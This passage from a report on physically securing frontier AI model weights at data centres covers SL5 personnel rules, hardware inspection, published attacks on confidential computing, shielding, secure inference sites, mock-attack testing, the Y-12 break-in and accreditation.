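Vetting will miss some people, so a site also needs rules that protect the weights from vetted employees. Under the SL5 draft, only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues also want software to require two people to approve operations on the weights, for instance by splitting a key between them.

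The two-person rule fails if both people work for the attacker. NIST suggests rotating duties to make collusion harder, but rotation can also make it more likely that two recruited insiders will work together at least once, and one shift may be enough to copy a drive. Suppose a site has 50 custodians, a foreign service has recruited two of them, and 1,000 tasks a year each need a pair (the figures are invented). If custodians always work with the same partner, the chance that the two recruits are partners is 1 in 49, or about 2%. If a manager draws a random pair for each task, the two have a 1 in 1,225 chance of sharing any particular task, but a 56% chance of working together at least once during the year.

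If custodians work in fixed pairs, an intelligence service that has recruited one knows whom to approach next. Rotating the pairs is probably still better if the site adds a check that the pair doesn't control, such as an exit search by guards who report to a different manager.

Anyone without SenL-5 clearance, including a vendor's engineer, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs everything the visitor does. An escort who doesn't understand the repair may watch a technician fit an altered part without realising it. Escorting also takes a lot of time at a site where hardware fails daily or even hourly. If two custodians accompany each of 24 one-hour repairs a day, escorting takes 48 person-hours, or six eight-hour shifts. The owner then has to clear more custodians, which gives a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. Leaving failed machines switched off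 and repairing them in batches would reduce the number of visits, but the machines would sit idle until the next batch.

### Equipment that arrives and leaves

Personnel rules do not help if the attacker altered a machine before it arrived. For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A change in a part's packaging or in the factory that made it can also prompt an inspection.

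They also ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that security features such as memory isolation work as specified. A sample works for this because a design fault will affect every chip. It is much less useful against an attacker who altered a single machine, because inspectors would have to check most of the delivery to be likely to find that machine.

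Inspection is weakest against changes inside a chip. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme approves chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. The SL5 draft requires links between sites to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that one compromised product does not expose the traffic. Developers can't easily do the same with accelerators, because so few companies make them.

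Parts that leave the site need the same attention. A failed drive may still hold model weights, so staff should destroy it inside the protected area, with two people present and a record that someone else checks. An accelerator's memory loses its contents without power, but the identity keys that the SL5 draft asks for are permanent. If a failed accelerator goes back to the maker for repair, the owner should stop trusting its identity before it leaves the building.

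### Whether confidential computing can replace guarded walls

Confidential computing seems to avoid many of these problems. It uses chip features to keep data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running, which a developer can check before sending its weights. If these features withstood anyone who could touch the machine, a developer could run its model in someone else's building without relying on the guards. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips preserve the confidentiality and integrity of models, even in shared or cloud environments.

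The chip makers' threat models do not cover physical attacks on running machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE), explains that the design does not trust the cloud company's administrators, or technicians who handle machines that are switched off. But it does trust whoever hosts the running machine not to attack it physically. The host and the administrators usually belong to the same company, so a customer who doesn't have to trust the company's administrators still has to trust the company not to attack the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

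Three attacks published in September and October 2025 show how much this exclusion matters. In each, the attacker adds a small device inside a server to defeat the protection of data in its main memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

| Attack | Chips affected | Equipment cost | Access needed | Reported time |
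|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel, older memory type (DDR4) | Under $1,000 | The server's hardware | Under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, older memory type (DDR4) | Under €50 | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Not given |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, current memory type (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | The server's hardware, plus control of its operating system | 3 or 15 minutes |

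The two times for TEE.fail come from a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses such chips. Both are short enough to fit into a repair visit. Cost is no obstacle either. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but that hobbyists could build the equipment it describes from second-hand parts.

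TEE.fail also affects AI chips that nobody has tampered with. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and used them to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running work without any TEE protection. A developer that relied on such a check could send its weights to an attacker's unprotected machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws to fix. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access. It said that an optional mode on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and told customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5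 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that appears to concern Battering RAM.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update, so owners cannot expect one to solve the problem. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version handles up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the older design partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

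These were demonstrations by researchers, and several of their targets were blockchain networks that anyone can join with a machine at home. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. In a guarded data centre, the attacker first has to reach the server. According to the forum post on permissionless TEEs, this is hard to do unnoticed, because someone has to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live system and retrieve the data. But KU Leuven gives maintenance staff as an example of people with the necessary access, and says its attack can be carried out without leaving a trace. Both can be right, since people in the room may see an attack that leaves no trace in the machine, unless the site lets technicians work alone.

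The researchers' proposed remedies also depend on guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only processors on a list of those they know to be in one. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded places, such as a cloud provider's data centres, resist these attacks better.

Confidential computing therefore cannot replace guarded walls, but it reduces the number of people a developer has to trust. It can keep out a remote administrator or another tenant's software, and it makes a stolen, switched-off server much less useful. The guards and custodians can then concentrate on people who can touch running machines.

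For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators with stronger protections than current products have. The accelerator, rather than the server around it, should control access to its memory. It should run only signed code and encrypt its links to other accelerators. It should also detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the computing cores, and might respond by erasing the data. Signed code is not enough, because an attacker who controls the server might combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The SL5 draft mentions two promising approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator checks the sequence of operations. The other is to restrict the accelerator to larger, already verified blocks of code.

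Chipmakers must build these features in before a chip goes into production, so developers have to ask for them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also require these accelerators to be kept inside a Red Zone, so a developer that obtains them still has to build one.

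## Building the protected area

How much a developer has to build depends on what its site already provides. RAND describes the physical measures for its security levels in an appendix, and an ordinary commercial site meets them only up to about SL2.

| Level | What the building must have | An ordinary commercial site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Most copies of the weights sit with a standard cloud provider | Meets this |
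| SL2 | Guards; entry for authorised people only | Meets this; RAND accepts any standard cloud provider |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public space; hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly ones for devices; guards who do not work for the building's owner | Often has the doors, but the landlord usually runs the guards |
| SL4 | At least a separate room, out of view of windows and away from thin shared walls; every route guarded so that not even two people together can enter without further approval | Falls short without a special arrangement |
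| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material | Falls far short |

RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4, though a "more boutique service" might. It asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it would hold even after all the others had failed. A gate and a server-hall door that use the same badge system therefore count as one layer, because anyone who controls that system can open both. Software and encryption can also count as layers, so the eight at SL5 need not all be physical barriers.

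The fullest public design for such a site is version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force and published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that works with engineers from AI developers, government specialists and colocation companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. A hardened building takes longer than six months to build, so developers have to build it before they make that decision.

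### From the fence to the hardened wall

To expose intruders early, Thiergart and colleagues want several layers around a Red Zone, such as a fence, controlled entry to the building and a controlled area inside it. These layers should influence the choice of site, since a building on a city street may have no room for them. Owning the surrounding land also keeps vehicles and eavesdroppers further away.

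Attackers usually study a site before they act, so its plans need protection too. NPSA advises owners to share sensitive design details only with people who need them. It also suggests talking to planning officials early, so those details stay off public planning websites. Owners often overlook the pits through which cables enter a site, and NPSA suggests locking and monitoring their covers.

Inside these layers, the draft separates Red Zones from Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information but can be in the same building. Red Zones can cover more than the server hall. Researchers who work on a protected model from a city office need a Red Zone there. If the system that controls the chillers also reads temperatures from the servers, it has a network path to them, so the owner has to move it into the Red Zone or cut the connection. NPSA asks owners whether their building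 management system connects to customers' networks, and whether staff run it from a secure area rather than reception. Cutting the connection is probably simplest, because the cooling plant can regulate itself by the temperature of the returning water.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. Ordinary office partitions often stop at a suspended ceiling, which leaves a gap that a person or a cable could pass through. Windows would let outsiders watch screens and pick up signals, so Thiergart and colleagues ban them unless a safety code requires one. Such a window must not open and needs shielding against radio and light.

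The barrier must also block sound to Sound Group 3 or 4 on the US government's scale. At Group 3, someone outside might faintly hear loud speech but could not understand it. This protection is more useful for an office than for a server hall, where the machines' own noise may be the greater concern. RAND cites researchers who extracted an encryption key from the sounds a computer made. We cannot tell from a rating based on human hearing whether an attacker with a sensitive microphone could do this through the wall.

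Every pipe, duct and cable needs a hole in the barrier. The draft requires these openings to preserve the integrity of the perimeter, which in practice means stopping people, drives and signals from getting through them.

Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule with anti-tailgating sensors at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone. People must also give a second proof of identity, which makes a borrowed badge less useful. The vestibule at the loading entrance has to be large enough for a server rack, or staff will want to bypass it.

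Intrusion sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors inside detect anyone who has hidden there or broken through a wall. A site that relies on delaying intruders also needs sensors on the wall. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones from Red Zones to prevent eavesdropping through conferencing equipment. Taken literally, the ban would include the security cameras that guards use to check alarms, so an owner should decide whether to allow them before choosing sensors.

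### Keeping signals inside

The draft calls for radio shielding around the whole Red Zone and a second shield around each rack that processes a protected model. The outer shield keeps signals from reaching an eavesdropper beyond the wall. The rack's shield protects against a device hidden elsewhere in the hall, and still works if the outer one has a fault. Signals can also escape along power cables, so the Red Zone has its own power conditioning, which makes it harder to infer the machines' activity from the power supply.

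The racks have to meet an NSA specification that requires them to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels cuts it to one ten-billionth. Whether this is enough depends on where the eavesdropper is and how long they can listen.

Suppose an eavesdropper with good equipment could only just read an unshielded rack from 1 kilometre away (the figures in this example are invented). A signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so in a car park 50 metres away it is 400 times stronger, and the shield has to remove 26 decibels. In a rented room 1 metre away, it is a million times stronger, and the shield has to remove 60 decibels. If the machine also repeats the same operation a million times with the same key, the eavesdropper can average the recordings to reduce the noise, which cancels up to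 another 60 decibels of shielding.

| Eavesdropper's position | Shielding needed, one recording | Shielding needed, a million recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Car park, 50 metres away | 26 dB | 86 dB |
| Rented room, 1 metre away | 60 dB | 120 dB |

In this example, a rack that meets the specification would be safe from an eavesdropper in the car park but not from one in the rented room, unless the outer shield provided the missing attenuation. Extra land adds limited protection, because doubling the distance weakens the signal by only 6 decibels. Changing keys often would help more, because it limits how many recordings the eavesdropper can average.

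Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or which emanation zone a Red Zone belongs to. These zones grade a location by how well distance and the building protect its equipment from eavesdroppers. Both decisions depend on how strongly AI accelerators emit, which somebody has to measure on the actual machines. For countermeasures, the draft refers to a 1992 NSA memorandum, but its title describes laboratory test requirements, so a builder will need other guidance on walls and filters.

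### Cables and Weight Enclaves

When network traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the Red Zone, it must travel in a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with tamper alarms. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted links between buildings, so that an attacker who has found a weakness in the encryption still has to reach the cable. An owner can build such a conduit across a campus, but building one across a continent is hardly practical. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough against a state.

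Each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility. A developer can have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. This avoids cables between enclaves that an attacker could tap, but it favours very large sites, because all the accelerators that share a training run over a fast network have to be in one place.

The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. RAND's SL4 rules out keeping weights in a room with untrusted devices. In the SL5 draft, machines outside the enclave may run AI-written experiments without a full human review of the code. Such machines are hard to call trusted, so a separate room seems the minimum. A separate building would also keep out the technicians who repair the other machines, but it needs more vestibules, guards and protected cable.

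### Fitting a data hall into rules for offices

ICD 705 took effect in 2010 for places where cleared staff read, discuss and process intelligence material. These are often offices and meeting rooms with some computers, so the directive should suit a developer's research offices well. It is harder to apply to the data hall, where both electricity and cooling have to cross the barrier. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that massive clusters of specialised chips consume vast amounts of electricity and require sophisticated cooling.

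A room 10 metres square and 3 metres high has 320 square metres of wall, floor and ceiling. A hall 100 metres square and 6 metres high has 22,400 square metres, or 70 times as much. Builders have to close every seam in that surface, and inspectors have to check the work.

Suppose the hall draws 50 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If the cooling water warms by 10°C as it carries the heat away, the site has to pump about 1.2 cubic metres a second. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, the incoming and outgoing pipes each need a cross-section of 0.6 square metres. The government's specifications for SCIFs generally require bars or grilles on ducts and similar openings larger than 96 square inches, or about 0.06 square metres. The owner could stay below that size with ten narrower pipes in each direction, but would then have 20 holes to seal and shield instead of two.

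Cooling the hall with outside air would be far worse. If the air warmed by 12°C, the hall would need about 3,500 cubic metres of it a second, all passing through metal honeycomb. The honeycomb blocks radio waves if its cells are much narrower than the wavelength, which is 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz. The cells therefore have to be well under 2 centimetres across, and they slow the air down. A shielded hall should instead recirculate its air and remove the heat with water.

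The choice of supply voltage affects who has to enter the Red Zone. Supplying 50 megawatts at 415 volts takes a total current of about 70,000 amperes, all of which has to pass through filters at the shield. At 13,800 volts the current is only about 2,100 amperes, but the transformers then have to be inside the Red Zone, and the people who service them need escorts. Filters do little to hide slow changes in demand, so the power company may still notice when a training run starts, although this does not reveal the weights.

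Data halls also need repairs far more often than offices do. In the previous section's invented example, technicians made 24 one-hour repairs a day. If each repair means opening a shielded rack, on average one rack is open at any time. The owner then has to switch off the whole rack during repairs or rely on the outer shield alone. The seals around rack doors also wear with use, so a rack that met the specification on delivery may not meet it two years later.

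Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how far Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Sharing saves money, but a saboteur who wrecks one cooling plant could stop two zones, and a false fire alarm could empty both. Metal pipes and cables that run between zones can also carry signals from one to the other. A developer worried only about theft could accept a shared chiller if it filters and seals the connections. A developer that also fears sabotage needs separate equipment for each zone, or enough spare capacity to keep running if one unit fails.

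A shielded hall is still possible despite these difficulties. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which is about 65 megawatts according to press reports, suggests that governments can protect halls of this size. But private builders cannot copy it because the details are secret. Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centres.

### From construction rules to targets

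ICD 705 is prescriptive, so a builder can follow it in full without knowing which attacker the room would stop. The owner can turn its rules into performance targets. The table below shows examples, using invented figures and the attackers from the earlier threat statement.

| Part | Construction rule | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | No gaps | Four people with hand tools need at least ten minutes to get through at any point, including around pipes |
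| Openings | Preserve the perimeter | Testers cannot pass a drive through any of them |
| Vestibules | Interlocking doors and sensors | At least 95% of attempts to tailgate or use a borrowed badge fail |
| Intrusion sensors | Cover all entry points | At least 95% of test attacks on the barrier raise an alarm before it fails |
| Shielding | 100 decibels at the rack | A specialist team that records for 90 days from the nearest place outsiders can reach recovers no key |
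| Protected cabling | Hardened conduit with alarms | Guards reach any point on the route before testers can open the conduit |

Of the targets, the one for shielding differs most from its rule. The rule's 100 decibels is a measured performance, but it describes the rack rather than whether the site leaks. A site could meet the figure and still leak through a power cable, or miss it and be safe because its accelerators emit very little. The owner should also state the conditions under which each target applies. For shielding, these should be normal operation, with worn seals and one rack open for repair.

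The construction rules are still useful because a builder can price a continuous wall and an inspector can check it before it is plastered, whereas nobody can test whether guards arrive in time until the guards are in place. Owners should therefore keep ICD 705 as a minimum and use the targets to decide where to exceed it.

### A site that only runs finished models

Another way to reduce the strain is to limit what the site does. In August 2026, RAND published a design for a secure inference data centre, a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs trained models but does not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An attacker who controls the receiving end of a diode cannot use it to send commands back.

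A diode alone does not keep the weights in, because the model's answers have to leave and an attacker could try to hide weights in them. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols for messages between the parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification says. RAND applies it to the most critical components and keeps features to a minimum, since a simple circuit is easier to prove correct. A proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out, such as a technician swapping the circuit, so the building still needs guards and inspections.

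The design's limits on connectivity, software and physical access would affect daily work. A model there could not freely browse the web or use outside services. Engineers could not try out a faster program at short notice, and repairs to broken accelerators might have to wait for a scheduled visit. The SL5 draft also covers training, so it has to allow more people, code and traffic.

Of the uses RAND recommends, national security best suits the restrictions. An intelligence agency that puts sensitive questions to one approved model could probably work within them. Emergency services are a less obvious fit because they need answers even when equipment fails, and RAND's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity rather than availability. These services would need spare capacity or a second site.

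RAND argues on engineering grounds that such a site is possible today, but it cannot yet point to a working one, and the next step it recommends is detailed design and prototyping. In 2024 RAND was more pessimistic and thought that off-the-shelf products could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The two views are compatible because the new design gives up the open connection and uses purpose-built components.

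A secure inference data centre protects only the copy of the model weights it holds. If the developer trained the model in an ordinary data hall and still keeps the weights there, a thief can steal them from that hall instead. RAND made this point about extra copies in 2024.

### What to decide first

A developer can sort its decisions by whether it could still change them within the task force's six months. The order and judgements below synthesise the requirements above, and local conditions will change some of them.

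| Order | Decision | Can it change within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which losses to prevent, which attackers to stop, and whether the site will train models or only run them | Only until design work is well advanced |
| 2 | The land, its neighbours and the distance to the fence | **No** |
| 3 | Security features in the accelerators | **No**; chipmakers must design them in years ahead |
| 4 | The boundary between Red and Black Zones, and the size and separation of each Weight Enclave | **No** |
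| 5 | Routes for pipes, power and data; which zones share plant | **No** |
| 6 | Walls, floor, ceiling and outer shield | **No** |
| 7 | Vestibules | The locks and sensors, but **not** the space |
| 8 | Shielded racks | Yes, if suppliers have them and the hall has enough space, cooling and power |
| 9 | Intrusion sensors and alarm lines | Mostly, if the builders left ducts for the cables |
| 10 | Guards, custodians, escorts and sweep teams | Partly; vetting and training take time |

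Planning for the accelerators comes early, even though they are among the last things to arrive. Pipe and power routes need to be settled before the walls go up, because otherwise the builder will have to cut holes in the finished shield. The plans also need to be secret from the start, since a developer cannot recall drawings that a planning office has published.

RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before paying for the next, but says those that need to move up several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest. A developer not yet sure it needs SL5 could therefore buy suitable land, build the shielded shell and leave room for larger vestibules and racks. It could then run the site at SL3, with fewer guards and custodians, until the threat justifies the remaining measures.

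## Testing the site and accrediting it

Once the guards have moved in, the owner can start replacing estimates with measurements. The owner tests individual parts first, because a mock raid on a building with faulty door sensors would only reveal a fault that a technician could have found in an afternoon.

### From single sensors to mock attacks

In a component trial, testers work on one sensor or barrier at a time. They can walk, crawl and run past a motion detector hundreds of times and count the alarms, so these trials give the most reliable figures an owner will get. Barriers are harder to test because the test destroys them. The owner can have the builders of the original wall make a spare section, with a pipe opening, and time a team breaking through it. Component trials don't test what people do once an alarm sounds.

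Timed response drills cover part of that. They show how quickly the guards get into position, but not whether they would win the fight. A supervisor triggers an alarm without warning and times the response. The owner needs the spread of times as well as the average. In the invented raid from the earlier calculation, an alarm at the hall door left the guards 390 seconds. Guards who average 240 seconds but exceed 390 in two drills out of 20 would arrive too late after one such alarm in ten. Drills at night and at shift changes are the most informative.

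Covert-entry tests measure how staff deal with deception. Testers arrive with a false badge or an invented repair order, or try to carry a test storage drive out past the exit search. A few people at the site, whom the US Department of Energy (DOE) calls trusted agents, must know about the test so that they can stop it before an armed guard hurts someone. Testers may not bribe or threaten a real employee, so they cannot reproduce the pressure a foreign intelligence service would apply. But a technician who volunteers to play a recruited insider can at least show how far a real one could get under the two-person rule.

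Testers check technical sweeps by hiding harmless devices and seeing whether the sweepers find them. To be 95% confident that the sweepers meet the 90% target in the invented threat statement, the owner needs them to find all 29 of 29 test devices within seven days, or 45 of 46 if they miss one. The same method works for altered machines slipped into a delivery. Either way, the result applies only to the kinds of device the testers planted, and a foreign service may have built a kind that nobody on the test team has seen.

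Force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team attacks the site and its guards try to stop it, come last because they test everything together. A data centre needs its own scoring rule for them. The attackers should count as winning if they could have got a key or a readable copy of the weights out of the building, even if the guards catch them a minute later.

### How nuclear plants stage a mock attack

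The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such exercises for decades. It visits every commercial nuclear power plant once every three years, along with two factories that process weapons-usable uranium. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes an inspection in two phases.

Inspectors first walk the site, note the number and positions of the defenders, and play out attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock adversary force carries out the scenarios against a team of the plant's guards, while a separate shift keeps protecting the plant. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach enough safety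 equipment that destroying it would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and they simulate the destruction. At the uranium factories, they may also try to steal material, and theft is closer to the problem at a data centre.

The 18 inspections in 2025 should have produced 36 exercises:

| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the site's approved strategy effectively | 30 |
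| Marginal | The guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but the attackers reached part of it first | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so nobody can tell who would have won | 0 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy | 2 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (twice) or the lapse in government funding (once) | 3 |

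An exercise can also count as indeterminate if the guards win by methods outside their plan or training. This rule is defensible, because improvisation that works once may not work again, but it means even a mock attack partly measures compliance with a plan.

After a failure, the plant takes temporary measures where appropriate and works out a permanent correction. NRC also treats an ineffective exercise as a performance deficiency and grades its significance on a colour scale from green (very low) to red (high). All eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 were graded green, which requires no further regulatory action once the operator has corrected the problem. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether these grades were fair.

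Results used to be much worse. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stricter rules for more than 20 years. He accepts that performance has improved significantly since then, but estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year.

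### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists cut through its fences and reached the wall of the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012), a local news site, named them as Megan Rice, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. The three activists daubed the building with paint and human blood, hung posters and beat the wall with a hammer.

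The sensors worked, but according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), nobody promptly sent an officer to look, although the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. A guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, against the rules, and missed the activists although they were in the picture. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance because they were used to crews turning up unannounced in the dark. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his car and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon and let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor took over.

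A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders cut through had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, as a similar site in Texas did, so repairs could wait. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported from a congressional hearing that one of two out-of-service cameras only needed switching back on and the other took 24 hours to repair. Managers had relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending a guard to check an alarm in person. That works only if guards take alarms seriously, and animals had set off so many at Y-12 that the guards might have been "numbed" to them, Oak Ridge Today reported from the hearings.

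Routine testing should have exposed some of these faults, but staff checked only that each device was sending a signal. If one broken feature had been working, it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the detection zone. Nobody could tell the inspector general how long it had been broken.

Quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' own assessments, had described Y-12's security systems as working properly since at least 2010. In *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Loretta Sanchez said that the company running the site had drafted its own evaluation for 2011. The company was rated "excellent" for security, which contributed to a $51 million incentive fee. In May 2012, DOE inspectors concluded that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. They were probably right about the sensors,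 but they had examined only the alarm system, not the people who were supposed to respond to it. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out how the faults combined to affect a particular building or area.

Cost cutting contributed to the breach. Before the storage building was finished in 2008, officials dropped a planned barrier that would have slowed the activists down, though they later disagreed about whether money was the reason. The guard company, ordered to plan for less funding, ended nightly patrols inside buildings and reduced the roving ones. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Security* (2014) reports that DOE and its nuclear weapons agency had also scaled back their inspections since 2009 and relied more on contractors to evaluate themselves. DOE's internal review concluded that weak oversight had "essentially blinded" senior managers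 to the state of the site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

During the inspection that followed the break-in, on the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard supervisor's patrol car. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) established that managers had circulated the test, with its answers, to many of the people due to take it. They said they had mistaken it for a training aid, which the inspector general found hard to believe. DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) also found that Y-12's replacement alarm system had significantly increased the number of false and nuisance alarms, and that operators could not do their jobs efficiently as a result.

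The episode shows that a well-funded site can lose much of its protection while its walls and most of its sensors stay as they were. It does not prove that a thief could have taken the uranium, because the activists never got inside the building. The same loss of protection could happen to the invented site from the earlier calculation, which started with an effectiveness of 0.76. If years of nuisance alarms lead operators to dismiss half of the real ones, and the guards take 420 seconds rather than 240 because someone drives over to look first, effectiveness falls to about 0.45. An owner would learn of this only by repeating the tests, and only if staff report bad results honestly.

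### What a clean record proves

Suppose a site holds ten independent exercises and stops the attackers every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The owner therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence.

| Exercises without a loss | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at two exercises every three years |
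|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 3 years |
| 10 | 26% | 15 years |
| 29 | 10% | 44 years |
| 59 | 5% | 89 years |

The last column uses the pace of the 2025 nuclear inspections. At that pace, the guards, the equipment and the attackers would all have changed long before the record became convincing. The exercises are also unlikely to be independent, because a scenario writer who overlooks a duct once will probably overlook it again. National totals do not solve these problems, because the 30 effective exercises in 2025 came from up to 18 sites, and a weak site can still perform well in a single exercise.

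A mock attack is also milder than a real one. No exercise team has the people or the preparation time of an OC5 operation, and the guards know that an exercise is coming. Safety rules limit what the attackers may break or climb. The NRC cancelled two exercises in 2025 because of the weather, but a real attacker might have used the bad weather to their advantage.

Expert judgement has to cover whatever the exercises leave out, and it can account for most of the estimated failure rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that exercises and component trials suggest a site stops 95% of the attacks a test team can stage. Experts think one real operation in five would use a method that no test team could reproduce, and that the site would stop half of those. The overall failure rate is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%, and ten of those 14 percentage points come from the experts' guess. More exercises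 would barely change this estimate. The experts should therefore write down their estimates separately, with reasons, before discussing them, so that later readers can see how far they disagreed.

### Who should sign

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues names the company's own chief security officer or site security manager as the accreditation authority, who decides whether this evidence is good enough to bring model weights into the building. That person replaces the government official who decides whether a SCIF meets ICD 705.

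Practical reasons support this choice. The security chief knows the site, can decide within days, and would not hold up a developer that needs to reach SL5 in six months. No outside body currently has the job. However, the security chief normally answers to executives who want the site running. Y-12's contractors also knew their site well, but their reports were wrong for years.

The alternatives have different weaknesses. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

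| Who accredits | Secret threat information | Independence | Speed | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's security chief | Little, unless a government shares it | Weak | Days or weeks | Knows the site; few people |
| A government official, as for a SCIF | Good | Strong | Slow; involved from the design stage | Few inspectors, with more experience of offices than data halls |
| A regulator, as for nuclear plants | Good | Strong in law, but exposed to industry and politics | Years to set up, then a fixed cycle | Specialists and mock attackers, if the budget lasts |
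| An independent auditor | Little, unless its staff hold clearances | Moderate, since the site pays | Weeks or months | Many auditors, few able to stage an attack |

SCIF accreditation is the closest model for accrediting the building. An accrediting official reviews the plans before construction, checks the finished room and can withdraw the accreditation later. But a private company normally needs a government agency to sponsor its SCIF for government work, and a developer training a commercial model has no sponsor.

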